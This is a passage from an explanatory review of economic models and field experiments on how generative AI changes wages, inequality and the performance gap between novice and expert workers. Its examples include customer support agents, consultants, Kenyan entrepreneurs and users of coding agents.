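To estimate the size of these effects, Althoff and Reichardt used a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, recording their test scores, jobs and wages. They also asked several language models how AI would change each of 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate case, AI saves about a quarter of working time and can take over 22% of tasks, and the most common change in a skill requirement is a drop of one point.

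Average wages rise by 28% in that case. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%, compared with 13% under slow progress and 33% under rapid progress. The lowest-paid workers gain most, and those at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing.

Simplification accounts for the fall in wage inequality, which would otherwise rise slightly. Augmentation raises average wages by 22% and automation by 8%, while simplification lowers them by about 3% because people who do easier tasks learn less.

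Althoff and Reichardt use radiology as their example of a simplified occupation. Between 2016 and 2024, as AI tools spread through American radiology departments, the number of radiologists grew by 23%, compared with 10% for all workers. Their pay rose by 30%, compared with 37%. Simplification should produce this pattern, although demand for scans could also have changed.

All these figures are calculated as if everyone used AI. In practice, people who learn quickly have adopted it sooner, so Althoff and Reichardt added a cost of adoption, which they estimated from American surveys in 2024. The cost is 28% of output for the slowest-learning quarter of workers and 22% for the fastest-learning quarter. A firm gives AI to a worker only if the gain exceeds that cost. Inequality still falls, by 15% instead of 24%, but average wages rise by only 0.3% instead of 28%, so some workers must lose while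 others gain.

The prediction about inequality is therefore much more reliable than the one about average pay. Althoff and Reichardt expect adoption to get cheaper and consider 0.3% conservative. That seems right, since a 2024 survey measures how people managed with that year's tools.

The prediction about inequality also has a weakness, because it relies on language models' estimates of how much AI lowers skill requirements. Those models, including GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, were far less capable than the best available by 2026. Althoff and Reichardt checked the estimates against job advertisements. In occupations with more predicted simplification, the expertise required in advertisements showed no unusual trend before 2022 and fell sharply afterwards. This is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

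Like most such models, this one has no unemployment, so telemarketers, all of whose tasks AI can do, simply move to other occupations.

### AI as adviser and AI as co-worker

People do most of the work in both models above, but in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025), AI can do the work itself.

Each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems she can solve alone. "Workers" take on problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". Answering a question takes some of the solver's time, whether or not she knows the answer. If each question takes half of her working period, and her workers can solve half of their problems, she can support four workers. If she can solve 90% of problems, the team of five solves 3.6 problems on average, compared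 with 2.9 if all five worked separately.

Ide and Talamàs model AI as a supply of identical agents with a fixed level of knowledge. In one version the agents can only answer questions, while in the other they can also take on problems alone, as a person would. Both versions assume there is more computing power than people can use, but never enough to pursue every opportunity for useful work.

In the illustrations, people are spread evenly across the scale, each question takes half a period, a basic AI solves 42.5% of problems and an advanced one solves 85%. The model then gives the following wages, where 1 is the value of one solved problem.

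| | Novice (solves 10%) | Ordinary expert (solves 80%) | Most able (solves 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.40 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.24 |
| Basic AI that works alone | 0.30 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI that works alone | 0.47 | 0.82 | 2.00 |

Novices benefit when AI only gives advice. The AI needs a person to advise, so some computing power always sits idle and competition drives the price of advice to zero. A novice with the advanced AI solves 85% of her problems, keeps all the proceeds and no longer needs a human solver. The most able person must now pay her workers more, because they could earn 0.85 with free advice, and her own income falls from 1.58 to 1.24.

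When the AI can also work alone, its advice is no longer free. An agent that solves 85% of problems by itself earns 0.85, so its time costs that much. The novice asks for help with 90% of her problems, and each question takes half a period, so she uses 0.45 of an agent's time. That costs her about 0.38 and leaves her with 0.47.

The most able person gains because she can direct AI agents in place of human workers. An agent that solves 85% of problems needs help with only 15%, so she can support about 13 agents. She raises each agent's success rate from 85% to 100%, and her income is the sum of those gains, 2. She earns the same with the basic AI because she supports fewer agents but adds more to each.

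A basic AI that works alone harms the novice in another way. The best solvers leave human teams to direct AI agents, and the novice has to rely on someone less able. In the example, her old solver could solve 81% of problems and her new one can solve 58%, and her wage falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

Ordinary experts are the most exposed to improvements in AI. With the basic AI, the expert who solves 80% of problems can direct agents and earns 1.30. Once the AI can solve more problems than she can, it takes over the advising, and she returns to routine work and earns 0.82, less than before AI. Ide and Talamàs prove that a person with the same knowledge as an AI that can work alone always loses from its arrival, and that any winners are among the least and the most knowledgeable people.

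A government that restricted AI to giving advice would help novices but lower total output. The distinction between AI as an adviser and AI as a co-worker may also explain why studies of AI seem to conflict. Experiments that give people an AI assistant tend to find that the least skilled gain the most. Ide and Talamàs contrast these with data on job advertisements, in which vacancies for entry-level office work fell after the release of ChatGPT and vacancies for senior roles rose. They read this as a sign that firms treat AI more as a basic co-worker than as an adviser.

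In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable people gain only if AI remains less capable than the best human. If AI can solve every problem, these people necessarily lose. The assumption that AI will remain less capable is the hardest one in the model to defend, at least in some fields, now that AI settles open problems in mathematics.

These models also rank everyone, including the AI, on one scale, although a lawyer may know less than a chatbot about statutes and more about her client. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) allows several kinds of knowledge. In its model, people's total pay falls when AI improves at things people do better, and rises when AI improves at things it already does better. If AI starts out behind people in everything, total pay falls before it rises. In the model with a single scale, the arrival of AI that can work alone always raises total pay.

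The supply of computing power also matters. Luis Garicano (2025), who devised the model of workers and solvers on which Ide and Talamàs build, considers in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* what happens if computing power exceeds the opportunities for using it. If computing is free and AI that knows more than almost everyone can work alone, he expects AI to do most tasks and people to contribute nothing. If the same AI can only advise, he expects everyone to work with it and wages to converge. Ide and Talamàs find that when computing power is this abundant, everyone less knowledgeable than an AI that can work alone becomes unemployed.

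### Where the models divide

| | Novices | Ordinary experts | The most able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukui and colleagues | Find work more easily, but at lower pay in highly standardised firms | Lose the advantage of suiting the job | Lose the same advantage |
| Althoff and Reichardt | Gain most | Gain less | Gain almost nothing |
| Ide and Talamàs, AI that only advises | Gain | Can lose | Earn less than if AI worked alone, and may lose outright |
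| Ide and Talamàs, AI that works alone | Lose if AI is weak, gain if it is strong | Lose if AI knows about as much as they do | Gain, unless AI matches them |

In Althoff and Reichardt's row, "novices" means people with low skills. A trainee lawyer with excellent verbal skills is new to her work, but in their model she would soon be among the people who gain little.

The models differ mainly on whether AI helps a person who is still doing the work or does the work itself. Althoff and Reichardt note that simplification resembles AI that only gives advice, and both favour the least skilled. AI that works alone favours the most able, as long as it remains less capable than they are. Ide and Talamàs mention the payments company Klarna, which used OpenAI's models to automate the work of more than 700 customer service agents, and Harvey, a legal system that reviews documents largely by itself but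 cannot deal with clients or argue in court. The same technology can be used either way. A new lawyer who puts her questions to a system like Harvey is in the position of the novice earning 0.85. If her firm lets the system review the documents and never hires her, she is closer to the one earning 0.30.

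## When does AI help novices more than experts?

In Ide and Talamàs's model, novices gain most when AI only gives advice. Customer support was one of the first kinds of work where a large company tried this, with AI suggesting replies to the people handling the conversations.

### A tool trained on the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software to small American firms. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of it diagnosing the problem. The company gave agents a tool built on GPT-3 that followed the conversation, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

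The company could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got the tool in different months, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues use difference-in-differences, comparing agents who had just received the tool with agents who had not. Their study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, found that agents with the tool resolved 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% increase from an average of 1.97. Their first working paper had put the gain at nearly 14%.

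Managers chose who got the tool first, and the agents they chose were already somewhat more productive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect using the date when each agent's team first got access, because an agent's own ability should not affect that date. The estimated gain was larger with this method, at 0.55 problems per hour.

Gains varied widely around the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by speed, share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction. The lowest fifth gained 0.5 problems per hour, or 36%. The top fifth had no measurable gain in output, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Similarly, agents in their first month gained 0.7 problems per hour, while those with more than a year's service gained nothing. New agents who had the tool from the start were resolving 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate that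 agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

### How the tool passed on expertise

The firm that built the tool trained it on the company's past chats, labelled by how quickly the agent finished and whether they solved the customer's problem. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The best agents tend to ask more questions before they propose a solution, and they know when to reassure an angry customer. Few of them could write these skills down as rules, but the model could learn some of them from examples, as Autor's argument about tacit knowledge suggests. The tool then showed weaker agents roughly what a stronger colleague might have written in each chat.

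Three findings fit this explanation:

- After the tool arrived, weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones.
- Agents who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month gained nearly 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. Agents chose how closely to follow the tool, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.
- The time saved was greatest on moderately rare problems, at about 14%. It was about 10% on the commonest questions, which covered payroll, taxes and account access, and 11% on the rarest. An agent may seldom have met a moderately rare problem, but the company's records contain plenty of examples.

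Agents seem to have kept some of the expertise. During outages, which lasted minutes or hours, agents who had used the tool for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, while those who had used it for only a month did not. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and they measure only how long a chat took, not whether the agent solved the problem.

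The company's pay scheme did not reward the top agents for what the tool had learned from them. Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets in their own chats, such as chats per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they could not tell whether the best agents' earnings changed. Those agents also increasingly followed the tool's suggestions, although their own work got slightly worse. If they write fewer original replies, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from.

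### Writing and consulting

An early experiment on professional writing gave a similar result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave college-educated professionals writing tasks online and let some of them use ChatGPT. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for 444 participants. ChatGPT raised writing quality by about 0.45 SD, enough to move an average writer above roughly 67% of the others, and cut the time taken by about 0.83 SD. Participants who wrote worse at the start gained more.

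*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) tested 758 already highly skilled consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI, and was then randomly assigned to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. The study used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023.

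About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, in 18 steps that included market analysis and a press release. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. Graders who did not know who had used AI gave an average score of 4.4 out of 10 to consultants without it, 5.7 to those with GPT-4, and 5.9 to those who also had the training. Consultants with AI also finished more of the steps and worked about a quarter faster. According to Cruces and colleagues, consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by about 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

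The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential. A spreadsheet seemed to give the answer, but details in notes from staff interviews changed it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless the consultant guided it. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the training.

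Graders who had not been told the right answer also rated how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. AI raised these ratings even for consultants who chose the wrong brand. This is a problem for anyone who buys cheap expertise, because a client who cannot check the analysis must judge it mostly by how convincing it sounds.

### People with different schooling

Software companies and consultancies hire people with similar qualifications, so studies inside them cannot show whether AI narrows the gap between people with more and less education. Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The 520 in the less-educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of a further qualification, while the other 654 had completed more than half of one.

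Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, with a report containing text, a chart and a table. The participant had to write a reply explaining the problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Another AI model graded the answers against a detailed scheme. Two students who marked a sample by hand gave very similar scores.

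| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Main task, with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up, people who had worked without AI | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Follow-up, people who had worked with AI | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

Without AI, the average person in the more-educated group did better than about 71% of the less-educated group. When both groups had AI, that figure fell to about 56%. Less-educated people with AI also did much better than more-educated people without it.

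Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. For one question, they had to explain its root cause as if to a boss who had not yet read the email. Less-educated people who had used AI did slightly better, by 0.171 SD, than less-educated people who had not. Among people who had used AI, the more-educated group was still ahead by 0.200 SD. That gap was smaller than the 0.300 SD gap among people who had worked without AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. AI closed three-quarters of the gap in assisted performance, but Cruces and colleagues could not show that it narrowed the gap in unassisted performance.

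Cruces and colleagues looked at participants who had asked the assistant for help with a large part of the task. Those who spent longer than the median on the task scored 0.73 SD in the follow-up, while those who were quicker scored 0.07 SD. The two groups' emails had been equally good. People chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may have been more conscientious. Also, the follow-up tested whether people understood a problem they had just worked on. Showing that they had gained expertise would require testing them on a new problem, preferably some weeks later.

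The two education groups sent the assistant about the same number of messages. The more educated group gave it more detailed instructions and was less likely to paste its answers unchanged, which may explain why a small gap remained.

### When a test has a maximum score

Some of this levelling may come from how researchers measure performance, because a test cannot record improvement beyond its maximum score. Suppose a novice scores 50 out of 100 without AI, an expert scores 85, and AI improves each person's work by 30 marks. The novice's score would rise by the full 30 marks to 80, but the expert's would rise by only 15 because it cannot exceed 100.

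| | Without AI | With AI, maximum 100 | With AI, maximum 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Expert | 85 | 100 | 115 |
| Gap | 35 | 20 | 35 |

On a test with a maximum of 100 marks, a novice can seem to gain 30 marks and an expert only 15, even though AI helped them equally, because the expert reaches the maximum. A test with harder questions and a higher maximum would show that the gap between them had not changed.

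Cruces and colleagues checked whether the test's maximum score explained why the gap between less-educated and more-educated people narrowed. With AI, only 13% of the less-educated group and 21% of the more-educated group scored close to the maximum, so it cannot explain most of the narrowing. It probably explains some, because more of the better-educated group had little room to improve.

Their results on finding the root cause show that whether AI helped less-educated people more depends on the measure. With AI, the share of less-educated people who found it rose from 49.5% to 84.1%, and the share of more-educated people rose from 64.7% to 88.1%, so the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to 4. But the share who missed it fell by about two-thirds in both groups, from 50.5% to 15.9% among the less educated and from 35.3% to 11.9% among the more educated.

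The narrower gap still matters to an employer who only needs someone to find the cause. Many jobs have a real maximum of this kind. Once a password has been reset correctly, for example, there is nothing left to improve. But this doesn't show that AI makes up for missing education in work where there is always room to do better.

A maximum score cannot explain the main results from the other two studies. Support agents have no fixed limit on how many problems they can resolve per hour. The consultants who used AI on the shoe task averaged less than 6 out of 10, so graders could have given the best of them higher scores.

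### When a bad day looks like low skill

Sorting people into halves by a first score creates a more serious problem. Some people in the lower half are weak, but others had a bad day or an unlucky question and would do better next time without any help. People in the upper half who were lucky will tend to do worse. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes low scorers seem to gain more than high scorers even if AI helps everyone equally.

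Suppose two consultants are equally good and would both score 4.5 on average. By luck, one scores 4 on the first task and the other scores 5. Both then score 5.8 with AI. The first seems to have improved by 45% and the second by 16%. These figures are close to the 43% and 17% in the consulting study, even though the two consultants are equally good.

This criticism applies to Dell'Acqua and colleagues because they compared each half's scores with AI to the same people's scores on the first task. It would have been safer to compare low scorers who got AI with low scorers who did not, and likewise for high scorers. Their other results suggest that first scores were a poor guide to skill. Among all the consultants on the shoe task, one extra point on the first task went with only 0.17 extra points on the main one. Two-thirds of these consultants had AI, which could also have weakened the link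 by narrowing the gaps between them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI improved the consultants' work on average, but weaker evidence that it helped the lower half more.

The same problem may affect an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year on the job. In early 2024, the company gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. On average, the assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and shortened chats slightly. It did not change how often customers came back with the same problem, probably because Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer stayed the same.

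Ni and colleagues also sorted agents into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the experiment.

| Agents, by earlier rating | Change in rating, agents with the assistant | Estimated effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | −0.16 | −0.28 |

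This looks like the strongest levelling in any of these studies, with the best agents harmed. But if low-rated agents had partly been unlucky, those without the assistant would have improved too. Subtracting their improvement would then make the estimated effect for the lowest fifth much smaller than the raw change, yet the two are almost the same. The regression that Ni and colleagues report has no separate time trend for each fifth, so it seems to have subtracted roughly the same trend from everyone.

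Luck probably played a part in the sorting. The average agent had only about 37 ratings in those four weeks, and individual ratings varied a lot, so chance alone would typically have moved an agent's average by about 0.3 points. The estimates also look suspiciously large. The highest fifth used the assistant in only 18% of their chats. For that to lower their average rating by 0.28 points, each use would have to lower that chat's rating by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe because agents were free to ignore the suggested messages.

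Some separate evidence suggests that the assistant harmed the best agents. Among the top fifth, it slowed replies later in the chat and led more customers to return within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues suggest that these agents switched to other customers more often and lost track of the conversation. Because the researchers did not sort agents by reply speed or customer returns, regression to the mean is a less obvious explanation for these effects.

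Brynjolfsson and colleagues took more care over regression to the mean. They averaged each agent's ranking over three months, which evens out some of the luck, and found that the output of the best third did not fall after the tool arrived. But they checked this only for agents who had the tool, so the result does not show what similar agents would have done without it. The small fall in quality among the top agents could still partly be regression to the mean, since the ranking was partly based on quality.

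Their results by length of service are the most convincing, because this kind of luck doesn't affect an agent's start date. After accounting for how quickly agents normally improve, agents in their first month gained a lot and those with more than a year of service gained nothing. Cruces and colleagues also avoid the problem, because they grouped people by schooling rather than by a test score.

### Percentages and absolute gains

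Percentages can make equal gains look unequal. If AI lets every agent resolve 0.3 more problems per hour, an agent who used to resolve one gains 30% and an agent who used to resolve three gains 10%. The difference between them is still two problems per hour, so if they were paid by the problem, the difference in their hourly pay would stay the same.

This does not explain the results in customer support, where the best agents gained nothing in absolute terms either. It also cannot explain the consultants' gains of 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half. For those to be equal gains in marks, the upper half would have had to start with scores about two and a half times as high as the lower half's, which is very unlikely among people one company had selected so carefully. Regression to the mean is a bigger worry for the consultants' results.

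Gains in speed can follow a different pattern from gains in quality. In the Argentine experiment, AI saved the more-educated group about a minute and a half and the less-educated group about one minute. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that AI narrowed the gap in speed. At Alibaba, the agents in the middle improved most in how quickly they identified the customer's problem, by about 11%, compared with 6% for the lowest fifth and 4% for the highest.

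### What stronger models might change

All these experiments used models far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. The support agents had GPT-3, the consultants had an April 2023 version of GPT-4, and the Argentine participants had GPT-4.1.

The results for the task that GPT-4 got wrong are the most likely to be out of date. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect new models to bring more tasks within AI's reach. A model that can connect a remark in an interview to a column in a spreadsheet would probably have helped the consultants choose the right brand. People would still risk accepting persuasive wrong answers, but on harder problems that fewer people can check.

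Better models could also level performance more. In Ide and Talamàs's illustration of AI that only advises, a more advanced model raises the novice's wage far more than the ordinary expert's. There was already a sign of this leveling in Argentina, where 64% of the participants who used the assistant pasted its text into their answers in full. If the model's answer is better than anything novices or experts could write, their scores will converge because they are handing in the same work, and an employer might then question whether it needs either group.

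Cruces and colleagues caution that stronger models could weaken or reverse AI's levelling effect. GPT-4.1 was good at organising information and writing clearly, which their less-educated participants found hardest. A later model might help most with work that only experts know how to ask for.

The people in these experiments also had little say in what they worked on. Customers brought the agents their problems, and the researchers gave everyone else a task with clear instructions. Business owners have to decide which problem to tackle and which advice to follow. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave AI advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya, it helped the stronger ones but hurt the weaker ones.

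## When does AI help experts more than novices?

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya through Facebook and gave about half, chosen at random, a GPT-4 adviser they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. The entrepreneurs ran fast-food stalls, poultry farms and cybercafés. The median owner was 26, had a degree and had been in business for a year.

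### Advice that left the choice to the owner

One owner asked the AI adviser how to stand out among the food stalls beside a minibus station. It replied with five suggestions, including a loyalty scheme and more unusual dishes, and the owner could ask for more detail on any of them. Otis and colleagues had given the model background on small Kenyan businesses so that it would suggest borrowing from family rather than seeking venture capital. The other owners received a standard business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed all the owners four times about revenue and profit.

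On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But the researchers had planned in advance to look separately at owners whose businesses had been performing above or below the median.

| Owners, by earlier performance | Effect of the adviser | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% lower |
| Above the median | +0.19 SD | −0.02 to +0.38 | 15% higher |

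The range of effects that fits the data reasonably well (the confidence interval) includes zero for the stronger owners, so their gain is less certain than the weaker owners' loss. The version in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker owners and a possible gain of more than 15% for the stronger ones.

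Regression to the mean cannot explain this result, because Otis and colleagues compared weak business owners who had the AI adviser with weak owners who did not. A maximum score cannot explain it either, because profits have no upper limit.

The researchers then read the messages. Stronger and weaker owners asked about the same topics, at about the same length, and received similar answers. A program used to tell the two groups apart from their questions did no better than guessing. Owners received about 24 suggestions on average, and the groups differed in which ones they acted on. Among weaker owners without the adviser, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points.

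Discounts are easy to offer but often a mistake. If a stall sells 100 plates a day at a profit of 20 shillings each and the owner cuts the price by 5 shillings, she has to sell 134 plates to earn as much as before. Stronger owners were more likely to describe changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé.

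This explanation is less certain than the result. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues instead attributed the result to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems, an explanation they later dropped. Higher profits may also reflect more capital or a better location, and an owner with savings can afford to act on advice that a poorer one cannot. Otis and colleagues do not know whether helping weaker owners choose better would remove the harm.

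### Outsiders who could plan an article but not write it

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could let experts in one job do another in which they are novices. The experiment took place in 2024 at IG Group, a British company that runs a platform for trading derivatives, where web analysts regularly write articles about investing for the company's website. The participants were 12 of these analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers. Each person planned an article, with its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it (Fortune, 2026). Some had IG's own AI tools and others had none.

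*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports average grades out of 5. The grades for the marketing and technology specialists cover only those who used AI.

| | Planning | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, the marketing and technology specialists both planned articles about as well as the analysts. The marketing specialists also wrote them about as well, but the technology specialists still scored half a point lower. AI cut planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

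Edward McFowland, one of the researchers, thinks planning an article resembles the structured work developers already do, while writing one is less structured and depends more on experience. A marketing specialist knows what a good article for customers reads like, so she can see what is missing from the AI's draft and add it.

This shows a limit on how far AI levels performance, not that AI widens the gap, since the technology specialists could have been much further behind without it. The analysts' averages also come from very few people.

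### Skill at working with the AI

In Kenya, the winners and losers differed in how well their businesses had done before. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) looked for a similar difference among 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while others could use anything except a language model. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

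The students who studied with ChatGPT averaged 56%, and the others averaged 48%. Students with higher grades did not gain more from ChatGPT, and neither did students who already knew more about the subject. The students who gained most were good at what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, which means making precise requests, checking the answers and refining them. Novices who were good at this gained the most, much more than novices who were not.

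Some of the novices with ChatGPT also received a map of the topics with a suggested study order. They averaged 45%, against 38% for novices who had only ChatGPT, and their scores were closer together. The map was most helpful to students who were poor at working with the AI. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The effect of the map is only weakly significant, though, and rests on small groups.

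The measure of competence is the study's main weakness. Anand and Idan first say that students rated their own competence in a survey, but later say that they inferred it from students' behaviour and never asked for a rating. The measure is also hard to interpret because the students were learning how language models work, which may be easier for someone who is good at using ChatGPT. Before the exam, 20 students left the group without ChatGPT and 9 left the group with it, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

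If Anand and Idan are right, AI makes subject knowledge less scarce but rewards another skill that few people have practised yet. People could learn this skill, and firms could partly replace it with a simple list of topics.

### Senior and junior researchers

Academic researchers have much freedom to choose what they work on, so a widening gap between experts and novices should be easy to find among them. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026) describes a paper by Tianyu Jiang, a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, and Yuqing Wang. They combined the publication records of economists in the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research network, with a survey of 227 academic economists.

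Among economists, greater exposure to AI was associated with a smaller gap in output between those who had research assistants and those who did not. It was also associated with a larger gap between seniors and juniors, even though juniors used AI more heavily and were more likely to use agents. Jiang and Wang therefore think seniors get more out of the same tool. In their model, AI takes over execution, such as cleaning data, which helps people who had nobody to do it for them and makes knowing what is worth studying more valuable.

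Among other social scientists, the pattern by career stage was the opposite. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) used difference-in-differences to compare social and behavioural scientists who adopted generative AI with similar researchers who did not. Adopters published more papers, in slightly better journals. A ProMarket article on the study (2026) reports that the increase was especially clear among early-career scholars and those outside English-speaking countries.

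Both studies could be right. Economics may reward experience more than neighbouring fields do, and help with English matters most to people who struggle to write in it. But neither study was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the Kenyan experiment. A young researcher who takes up AI early might have published more anyway, and matching her to someone with a similar record would not correct for that.

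Rembrand Koning, who co-authored that study, told TIME that if AI mainly helps more experienced people, "it might take out the lowest rungs of the labor market".

### What coding agents do to the gap

A coding agent takes an instruction, such as "add a page for resetting passwords", reads the existing program, writes the code, runs it and fixes what fails. It resembles the AI that works alone in Ide and Talamàs's model. That kind of AI favours the most able people because they can direct it.

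The best-known trials of AI in programming studied only experts. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers. They brought 246 tasks from open-source projects on which they had worked for an average of five years, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. AI slowed these developers down even though they could judge its work better than almost anyone.

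METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. Becker and colleagues think the true gains were larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they might have to do them without it. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would have taken him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long each task took.

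*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found an average speed-up of about 6%, with the developer who gained most about 25% faster. The differences would probably be larger if the missing tasks were included. METR (2026) estimated from records of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the time saved by its seven technical staff in January 2026 ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13. A language model estimated how long the work would have taken by hand, so the individual figures are uncertain. Workers' own reports are no more reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers put their median speed-up at a factor of three. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their gains before, gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added.

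Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares experts with novices across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at that task. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical instruction from a novice led the agent to take five actions, compared with twelve for an expert.

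Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user got what she wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as code that passed its tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, while users at intermediate level or above reached it in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. Most of the advantage was between the novice and intermediate levels.

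Experience as a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but counts as an expert at the task of scripting an account reconciliation, because she knows exactly which rules the script must follow. If these figures are typical, agents are making coding ability less scarce, but not the understanding of what the code is for.

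The figures do not show that the agent widened the gap between experts and novices, however, because everyone in them had it. If novices would have completed 1% of these tasks without the agent and experts 25%, the agent would have narrowed the gap from 24 percentage points to at most 18. Claude also judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected her. A session that was going badly could therefore make the user look like a novice. Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in finding that it rewards workers' expertise.

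More direct evidence suggests that AI agents can narrow the gap between stronger and weaker programmers. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people programming with an agent to people programming with a chatbot. Better programmers did the first task more accurately among chatbot users, but programming ability made no difference to accuracy for those using the agent. In both groups, the better programmers understood the resulting code better.

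AI may seem to close the gap between experts and novices unless someone checks the work closely. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals analysed data with an agent while thinking aloud. Experts broke the plan into parts, steered the agent and questioned its results, while novices pasted in the task and accepted what came back. Expertise made more difference to whether the analysis was valid and the person could defend it than to whether it looked complete. The sample was small, and nobody did the work without AI.

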